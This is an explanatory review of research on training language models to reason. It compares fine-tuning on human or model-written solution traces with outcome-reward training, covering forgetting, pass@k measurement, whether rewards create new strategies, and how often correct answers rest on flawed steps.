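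The researchers then replaced a growing share of the right-answer traces with these flawed ones. Accuracy on MATH500 was 18% with a quarter of the traces flawed, about the same as with human solutions. It fell to 14% with half flawed, 12% with three quarters and 8% with all of them. A useful trace therefore seems to need mostly sound steps as well as wording that is natural to the model.

This suggests a compromise for those who want models to reason in human steps. DeepSeek-AI had people reword a model's traces to make them pleasant to read. Chandra and colleagues instead had a model reword people's solutions to make them easier to learn. The reworded solutions are still in plain English, and a reader can check that they follow the person's argument.

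### A handicap is not a ceiling

These experiments don't show that human solutions limit a model's ability. The people who wrote the MATH solutions could solve the problems, yet Gemma-2-2B still got 83% of the test problems wrong after training on those solutions, so the limits of human ability can't explain its failures. DeepSeek-AI's argument applies to models that are already as capable as the people they imitate, and nobody can test it on models that solve a fifth of the problems from school competitions.

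The largest model that Chandra and colleagues trained had 9 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. Human writing may be less unfamiliar to a larger model before fine-tuning. They also studied only SFT, so a later round of outcome-reward training might close or widen the gap between training on human-written traces and training on model-written ones.

The human texts were also finished solutions, written to explain an answer briefly, whereas MIRI's were meant to be records of people thinking. A record with false starts and corrections might be closer to a model's own writing than a textbook solution is, or further from it. A developer could check by measuring the model's starting loss on a few samples before paying for a large collection.

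The human solutions in GSM8K include machine-readable notes after each calculation, such as "2/2=1" in double angle brackets, and the researchers' sample prompts contain these notes. If the training text also contained them, some of the distance came from the notation rather than from how people explain things.

### What a model forgets when it imitates

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, summarizes the argument about learning rules. The paper compared SFT with outcome-reward training on arithmetic and navigation tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward-trained models coped better with written rules and visual variations that they hadn't seen in training.

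SFT may also damage skills that a model already has, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that improves at mathematics but can no longer write programs hasn't clearly become more able. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this loss by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated tasks, including general knowledge and programming.

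Researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. With outcome rewards, the old skills stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved. With SFT, models improved at the new skill only by losing old ones, and the loss was steepest in mathematics. SFT on the science questions gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

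A model that has kept a skill can also score badly because it answers in a new format. To check for this, the researchers compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the reward-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. So SFT had changed more than the model's answer format.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the trained model had moved from the starting model on the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

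$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $y$ runs over the possible replies to a question $x$. The divergence is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as replies that were likely under the starting model become unlikely. Its average over questions from the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96%, and changes in the model's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

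Outcome rewards tend to keep the model close to its starting point because they reinforce attempts it was already fairly likely to make. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever text the developer supplies, however far that is from what the model would have written. There is also a proof that, in a simplified setting, reward training ends at the model closest to the starting one among all those that always answer correctly.

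### An ideal source of examples

If distance causes forgetting, SFT on examples that keep the distance small should avoid it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the image experiment, where a small network labelled handwritten digits and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose the network initially gives an image of a 4 a 30% chance of the label 4, 10% for each of 0, 2, 6 and 8, and 30% for the odd labels together. Training it to label every even digit 0 requires moving 90% of the probability to 0.

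The ideal labels move the 30% probability on odd digits to the even digits, in proportion to the probability each already has, so 4 gets 43% and the other even digits get 14% each. Training on these labels makes the network always right while changing it as little as possible. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on them, the network forgot less than it did with outcome rewards, so imitation itself wasn't the cause of forgetting in this experiment.

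They showed the ideal source only for the digits. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the starting model's own attempts that reached the right answer. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama and Qwen models trained on such attempts still forgot more than those trained with GRPO to a similar level.

This seems to conflict with the digit result, but a fixed sample covers only part of what a model might write. Repeated training on one solution makes its wording more likely at the expense of others. The text also stops being on-policy as the model changes. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused much less forgetting when they generated new attempts at the start of each pass through the data. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but then the model didn't reach the same level on the new task, even with more training.

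Both groups tested other explanations for why the model forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues removed the part of GRPO that makes failed attempts less likely and rewarded only the successes, and the model still forgot no more than with full GRPO. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, which seldom made much difference. In both studies, the main cause was that the model learned from its own current attempts.

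In Chen and colleagues' instruction-following tests, SFT on traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes improved the smaller models more than GRPO did, but it also caused the most forgetting.

Human annotators would be a poor source of ideal training solutions, because they would have to write in the model's style and rewrite everything as the model changed. A developer could instead have the current model reword human solutions before each training pass. This would combine the rewording that helped Gemma-2-9B with the fresh text that reduced forgetting, though the two benefits might not add up.

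### Giving imitation as much data as reward

Comparisons of SFT with outcome rewards often use the same questions for both methods but different amounts of text. GRPO may use eight attempts at a question, while SFT uses one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this difference matters.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and then gave it twelve tests in other areas, such as science, planning and everyday reasoning. Its average score was 33.8 before training and 43.8 after GRPO. For SFT, they used traces from the larger Qwen3-14B, the GRPO-trained model, or both.

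| Source of the SFT traces | One correct trace per question | As many traces as GRPO used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

SFT caught up with GRPO when both used about 138,000 traces. The best mixture took 90% of its traces from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. Its lead of 0.6 over GRPO is small relative to the standard error of about 0.4 on each average, and the researchers didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. Results on a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, were similar, with 42.6 for the best mixture and 42.5 for GRPO.

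About 98,600 of the 138,000 traces had wrong answers. Without them, SFT scored slightly below GRPO. Hou and colleagues suggest that the traces with wrong answers contain correct intermediate steps, the same explanation that Chandra and colleagues gave for Gemma and Llama.

More computation doesn't explain the gain from extra data. When the researchers trained for longer on fewer distinct traces, the model did worse on the general tests than with the full set. They think the larger set helps because it covers a wider range of unusual methods for solving problems. They had a model identify the methods in each trace, such as arguments from symmetry or from odd and even numbers. When they removed traces with rare methods from the training data, the number of correct solutions using such methods fell from 108 to 40 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

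So SFT on enough suitable traces can generalize as well as GRPO. But the most suitable traces came from a model that had already gone through GRPO, so the developer still has to do the reward training first. SFT on Qwen3-14B's traces did much worse on the general tests, though in mathematics it nearly matched GRPO, averaging 50.3 against 50.9.

The averages outside mathematics also depend heavily on MMLU-Pro and its extension, MMLU-Pro+. With one trace per question, these two tests account for about 70% of GRPO's lead over SFT, whether the traces came from Qwen3-14B or from the GRPO-trained model. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing should score around 10%. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's traces scored 1.1%, which suggests the scoring program couldn't find most of its answers. Part of SFT's apparent failure to generalize may therefore come from responses that were unfinished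 or not in the expected format.

### Copying only what the examples show

Cheng and colleagues proposed a reason why SFT depends so much on its examples. Their simplified model solves a problem by choosing a strategy and carrying it out. If several strategies work on a training problem, outcome rewards reinforce every working strategy the model tries, while SFT reinforces only the one in the example. In the cookie problem, SFT on the human solution can discourage the shorter solution that uses batches of 24, a strategy that a later problem might need.

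In their theory, SFT works well on a new kind of problem if the training examples happened to show a strategy the problem needs, and badly if they showed only others. Outcome rewards can cause forgetting too, when the strategies that succeed in training don't work on the new problem.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT on 40,000 mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B. They also ran GRPO twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems alone and once with 5,000 programming problems added.

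| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO on mathematics | GRPO on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 36.7 |
| IF-Eval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 20.6 |

SFT did far better than either GRPO run on AIME, which tests the kind of problem SFT trained on. It also beat them on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, which it didn't train on, a counterexample to the claim that SFT only memorizes. But its scores collapsed on programming and following instructions. GRPO also lost some ability to follow instructions and use tools, though less than SFT did.

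The AIME scores show how much a model can gain by imitating a stronger one. The model trained with GRPO had generated about 1.6 million attempts by then and was still far behind. It might have caught up with more training, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's much longer run suggests, but copying good traces clearly improved the model faster at first. This fits the strong AIME score that one of DeepSeek-R1's intermediate models reached through SFT alone.

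The same SFT traces helped Gemma-3-12B-IT less. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 25.9 to 31.4, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 38.1 to 32.8. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the traces coming from Qwen3-32B, which writes more like another Qwen model than like Gemma. That would fit Chandra and colleagues' account of distance. However, Gemma-3-12B-IT had also already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen model was a base model, so Gemma may have had more existing ability to lose.

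Some of the losses again look like formatting problems. Both SFT models scored 0.0 on a science test and on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, although their starting models scored between 35 and 62. Bad reasoning alone would hardly make every answer wrong, so it is more likely that the models wrote long traces and never produced an answer that the scoring program recognised.

If Cheng and colleagues are right about strategies, collecting only one human solution per problem is a poor way to use human knowledge. People often solve the same problem in different ways, and a model trained on all of those solutions would learn more of the strategies needed for later problems. That would be a reason to pay for several reasoning paths per problem, as Interconnects guessed OpenAI had done for o1.

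### Rewarding a human standard of reasoning

People can also influence how a model reasons without writing any traces, by choosing what the reward measures. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, did this for abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor or detective does. They compared GRPO with a reward for correct answers alone and GRPO with this reward:

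$$R=\frac{r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{direction}}}{3}$$

The coverage score is the share of the observations that the trace addresses. The direction score is 1 if the trace reasons from evidence to explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it does both. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, assigns both scores.

In one test question, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling happily. The model must choose whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. The model trained only on correctness wrote that he saw a shooting star reflected in the water. The other model wrote that people throw coins into fountains and that Brad was looking at the fountain rather than the sky, so it chose the penny.

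The researchers trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on eleven unseen tasks, including medical diagnosis and finding faults in programs. Rewarding correctness alone raised the average score by 4.7 points. The combined reward raised it by 7.4 points and did better than correctness alone on every task for every model.

Accuracy rose even though the combined reward can favour a wrong answer. A trace with a wrong answer but perfect scores for coverage and direction gets 0.67, while one with a right answer but no credit for reasoning gets 0.33. For these tasks, rewarding a human idea of good reasoning helped the models find right answers.

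The judge was at least 15 times larger than the models it scored, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge rather than the standard it applied. When a model's attempts at a problem are all correct or all incorrect, a reward for correctness gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the judge's scores still distinguish between them. For that reason alone, a different standard might have worked as well.

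### Which combinations researchers have tested

Most of the comparisons between SFT and outcome rewards use traces that models wrote. Cheng and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, and Hou and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and a GRPO-trained model. Shenfeld and colleagues took their mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1 and their science traces from GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues used a larger Llama model or the starting model itself. These comparisons bear on how copying affects a model, but they don't test human solutions.

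Chandra and colleagues found that human solutions were further from the model's own writing than these traces were. If that distance causes forgetting, human solutions might cause more of it than the traces did. But Chandra and colleagues didn't measure forgetting, and the forgetting studies didn't measure the effect of human authorship. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same problems, one with outcome rewards, one on human solutions, one on reworded human solutions and one on a stronger model's traces, and then test all of them on new and old skills.

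| Author of the traces | Learning method | Compared with | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | SFT | SFT on a stronger model's traces | Chandra and colleagues |
| People, with a model rewording them | SFT | SFT on the original wording | Chandra and colleagues |
| A stronger model | SFT | Outcome rewards | Shenfeld and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Hou and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |
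| The starting model | SFT | Outcome rewards | Chen and colleagues |
| A reward-trained version of the model | SFT | Outcome rewards | Shenfeld and colleagues; Hou and colleagues |
| The model in training | Rewards for answers and reasoning | Rewards for answers alone | Salimi and colleagues |
| People | SFT | Outcome rewards | None of these studies |

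## Whether outcome rewards create new ways of reasoning

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without human-written traces, hoping the model would find ways of reasoning that nobody had shown it. Its competition scores rose substantially. The training may have taught the model to reason in ways it couldn't before, or the rewards may have made it use more often ways of reasoning that it had picked up from its pretraining text and used only occasionally.

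*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning text, so R1-Zero's training was free of human reasoning traces only after pretraining. Rewards may therefore have only made familiar reasoning more common. If so, a model trained this way should depart less from human habits than critics fear or supporters hope.

### Giving a model many attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. If a test allows only one attempt, the model will nearly always fail. If it allows 100, the model has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). A one-attempt test can therefore make a base model seem unable to solve a problem that it sometimes solves.

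Pass@k measures this chance. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Researchers then average pass@k over all the problems in a test. On a single problem, a higher success rate always means a higher pass@k, but average pass@1 and average pass@k can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is 87%. If training then raises one success rate to 60% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% while pass@100 falls to 50%.

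### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after outcome-reward training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

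They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, using 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows scores on held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
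| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the Omni-MATH problems, but the trained model solved fewer of them than the original when each had 256 attempts per problem. The drop was much smaller on MATH500, where the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by a point before it fell.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the counts were 23 and 20, and the base model had solved all but one of the 20.

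Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what its reward-trained version can do. As further evidence, they found that on two AIME problems, the trained model's traces were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical traces.

A trace's perplexity under the base model could miss an important difference, because it averages over every token. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a single choice to which the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A trace can therefore have ordinary perplexity even if its reasoning depends on a choice that the base model would almost never make.

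Imitation widened the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. This result fits poorly with the view that imitation limits what a model can learn and rewards remove that limit. But DeepSeek-R1 is a far larger model that had itself learned from rewards, so the comparison doesn't show where its reasoning came from.

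### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Some of a base model's successes over many attempts could therefore be luck.

To check whether the models had reached correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also pointed to programming, where models can't pass a full set of tests by guessing and the base models still caught up with the reward-trained ones.

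Judging a trace is harder than it looks, though. One base-model trace printed as correct answers a question about how many of 900 residents own all four of the items listed. It uses the right formula but gives one total as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. Because it subtracts the second total from the first, the two mistakes cancel and it reaches the correct answer, 73.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected mainly that models can reach right answers by luck. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each reasoning trace several times and checked some of its judgments by hand.

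The base model Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with its reward-trained version on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure it stayed behind on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The reward-trained model's advantage was much less clear on MATH500, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

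Wen and colleagues also explained how rewarding only the final answer can still improve the steps. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, and 20% of a model's traces are sound. With a large group of attempts, GRPO gives sound traces an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning, though slowly, as long as it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Late in their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

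Rewarding correct answers can make good reasoning more common, but that doesn't show that any of the reasoning is new, because the model has to produce some sound reasoning traces before training can favour them.

A later result suggests that the gap depends partly on test conditions. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gave 50 hard problems to a model that had not yet had reward training. With its thinking mode off, the model reached the right answer at least once on 48% of them but wrote a valid trace for only 16%, which supports Wen and colleagues. When the researchers turned thinking mode on and allowed 16,000 tokens, the same model came close to its reward-trained version over many attempts.

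### Running out of tokens

The token limit affects nearly all of these comparisons. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the models they had started from and split each change in accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" comes from answering before the token limit, and "reliability" comes from being right more often once finished. "Reach" comes from problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the problems lost in the same way.

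At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this reflected the limit itself rather than a difference in what the models could work out. On problems where the reward-trained models had done better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. When Yang allowed the starting models 64,000 tokens, they scored 80%. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, the gain came mostly from reliability.

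Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then looked at 144 physics problems that only a reward-trained model had solved. That result held up for only about five of them (3.5%) when checked by further sampling or a reading of the traces.

The 20 models came from only seven starting models, all of which could already write long chains of thought, often because they had learned from a stronger model's traces. Rewards therefore had less to add than in a run like R1-Zero's. Eight attempts are also too few to reliably detect problems that a starting model can solve only rarely. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, it would fail all eight attempts 85% of the time, which would make reach look larger than it is.

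### Longer training and less familiar tasks

Supporters of outcome rewards reply that the experiments stopped too early. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged training on several kinds of task widened the range of problems a model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and ended before the model had explored much.

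The run in the table above doesn't test that idea well, because 450 steps at 128 problems per step take a model through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Repeating so few problems may well narrow a model's reasoning, but long training on varied problems might not have the same effect.

But Yang's 20 models included a later version of ProRL's model, and its gain on physics at the training limit came entirely from finishing more of its answers. The most likely explanation for the difference is that ProRL's largest gains came on artificial puzzles that the starting model could hardly do, while Yang tested subjects that model already knew well.

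Results published by Cheng and colleagues in October 2026 support this reading. After reward training on mathematics, their models usually solved fewer mathematics problems than before when allowed 1,024 attempts at each. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen model rarely solved at first, the same training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

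In the same study, the average number of different strategies in the Qwen model's traces fell from 3.24 per question before training to 2.66 after, across 240 questions with 16 attempts each. But 12.7% of the trained model's traces used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, for example, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used a faster binary search.

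Sixteen attempts can't establish that the base model lacked a strategy. If it used a strategy in 2% of its attempts, that strategy would be missing from a set of 16 attempts 72% of the time. Binary search is also a standard textbook method that was surely in the base model's training data, and further training made the model more likely to use it here. Cheng and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting this is enough to widen coverage. Pass@k depends mainly on problems with a success rate near one in $k$, and training can raise those rates without adding any strategy.

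### How little of the text changes

If rewards mostly change which reasoning a model chooses, the changes within a trace might be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter base model alongside its GRPO-trained version. The base model generated the text, but whenever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

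Inserting about 4% of the tokens in the base model's output raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised it to 13.2%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the rest of the gain, so the later insertions depended on what the model had written so far.

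*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect: fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its performance close to that of its reward-trained counterpart. The researchers traced such cues to associations in the training data, and could remove a cue's effect by changing those associations. In these cases the model had evidently learned to reason before it received any rewards, and the opening words only triggered that reasoning.

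The 4% figure may understate the influence of the borrowed choices. The mixed traces averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed choices, and each one changed the text that the base model continued from. The base model therefore doesn't deserve much credit for the remaining tokens.

The mixture kept more of the base model's variety. Over 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the gain in accuracy is therefore possible without the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

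### Habits a model needs beforehand

Some models improve far more than others under the same rewards. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two 3-billion-parameter base models, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

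The researchers looked for four habits in the models' traces: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Its accuracy later jumped at the same time as it began checking results and abandoning failing approaches more often.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, researchers gave Llama a short round of SFT on traces written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed the habits. When Llama was then trained with the same rewards as before, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces filled with meaningless placeholder text of the same length didn't help, so longer responses alone didn't explain the gain. Traces that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as those that ended in correct ones.

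Rewards led the model, which started with all four habits, to check its work and backtrack more, and to set goals and work backwards less. Gandhi and colleagues argue that rewards can only strengthen a behaviour that already appears in successful attempts.

The researchers found that these habits were infrequent in 200,000 documents of mathematical web text, which fits the complaint that people leave false starts out of their written work. They collected documents that did show the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. This also let Llama match Qwen, but training on a control set of the same size, made from documents with few of these habits, did not.

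So a little text that shows people changing their minds may prepare a model for training with rewards better than many polished solutions do. The experiment used a small puzzle and small models. A machine also wrote or rewrote every trace, so the experiment does not show whether people's own records of their thinking would work as well.

### New combinations of old steps

Nobody knows exactly what text a commercial base model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether anything it does is new. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a controlled study by generating all the training text for their small models. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out answers that were right by luck.

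On problems with 2 to 10 operations, rewards raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues reported. On longer problems, rewards raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points when the researchers trained the models on problems just beyond their range, with 11 to 14 operations. The models also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved before.

Rewards helped the models apply a skill in a new context only when pretraining had included enough examples of that context. In another experiment, the researchers set the same arithmetic in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the new context made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, later training with rewards didn't transfer the skill to it, even though half of the reward problems used that context. When simple two-operation examples made up 1%, the models went on to solve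 problems with 20 operations in that context.

When the computing budget was fixed, using most of it for next-token training and then a little for reward training gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems just beyond the familiar range. More reward training worked better on the hardest problems.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, reached a similar conclusion with chains of simple operations on text. The SFT traces used every operation, and rewards taught the model to separate the operations and combine them in new ways. The model did best when the reward problems called for combinations that the SFT traces had not shown. If the reward problems left out an operation, the model had to practise it in combination with others, because practising it alone didn't make up for the omission.

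Whether such combinations count as new reasoning depends partly on how the term is defined. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it could produce any proof given unlimited attempts. Similarly, a Go player who chooses legal moves at random would eventually play every game that AlphaGo Zero has won, but that doesn't mean AlphaGo Zero learned nothing.

Changes in the probability of each step also multiply over a long solution. Suppose a proof needs 30 separate decisions and a base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It would find the proof about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts, which is effectively never. If training on other problems raised each probability to 90%, the model would succeed about 4% of the time. Training would only have made existing choices more frequent, but the model could now find a proof that no feasible amount of sampling would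 have produced before.

Rewards can't teach a model to write a proof by having it practice a proof it never completes, because there is no success to reinforce. The model first has to learn the separate decisions in the proof on easier problems. This fits the finding that rewards extend a model's abilities when problems lie just beyond its range, and it explains why tests on familiar mathematics find so little that is new.

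### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

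No person had written a proof of the conjecture, so the model can't have learned one by copying. The model's proof is much stronger evidence than any school competition score that models can produce results beyond human examples. It also rules out the simplest version of the claim that a model trained on human text can only repeat what people have already worked out.

Outcome rewards may not deserve the credit, since a new construction may still combine known techniques. The experts who examined OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, released later that month, accepted the result but said the earlier human work it depends on had not been properly credited (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

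Pretraining was improving quickly in the same period. Using figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's base models had improved at predicting unseen text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. A stronger base model would do better under any later training. The amount of computation spent on the search also matters. Because Lean rejects bad proofs automatically, a laboratory can make many failed attempts for each success, which is the situation that pass@k describes.

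Yue and colleagues could test their claim because anyone can download and sample the Qwen and Llama base models. OpenAI's base models aren't public, so outsiders can't do the same for the model that produced the Unique Games proof. OpenAI could give the version that preceded reward training the same tools and number of attempts, and see whether it ever found the construction. If it didn't, the company would still need to disclose what traces the model had imitated between the two versions, and who wrote them, before anyone could credit the rewards for the proof.

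## Whether the written steps account for the answer

Lean can check OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture no matter how the model found it. Most answers come without a formal proof, so anyone deciding whether to trust an answer has to rely on the model's written steps. Those steps help only if they are sound and the answer depends on them, and an outcome reward tests neither condition.

### Human solutions against checked answers

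In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared SFT on human solutions with training on outcomes, which the recent studies of forgetting and generalization didn't do. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school problems in GSM8K. They trained one copy of the model on the human solutions. For another copy, they put five worked examples in the prompt, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, and ran SFT on those with the right answer, much as in STaR. They repeated this for five rounds and kept the best result. Both copies learned by SFT, so the main difference was whether people or the model wrote the solutions.

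Each model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The researchers took either the most common answer or one chosen using a scoring model, which was trained on final answers or on people's step labels. Human raters then checked 200 solutions from each system that had reached the right answer, looking for wrong steps.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
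|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | Most common answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right answers only | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

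The first two models solved nearly the same number of problems, but the one trained only on right answers made a wrong step along the way much more often. The raters disagreed a lot about which steps were wrong. If a step counts only when both raters marked it, the rates are 4.8% for the model trained on human solutions and 7.9% for the one trained only on right answers. If one rater is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%.

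Some of the wrong steps were closer to garbled English than to bad mathematics. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on right answers correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". A reader can work out what that sentence should have been, but a few like it in a longer solution could make the argument impossible to follow.

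Sounder steps also made it easier to tell which answers to distrust. When each system declined the 30% of questions on which its scorer was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and threefold for the other.

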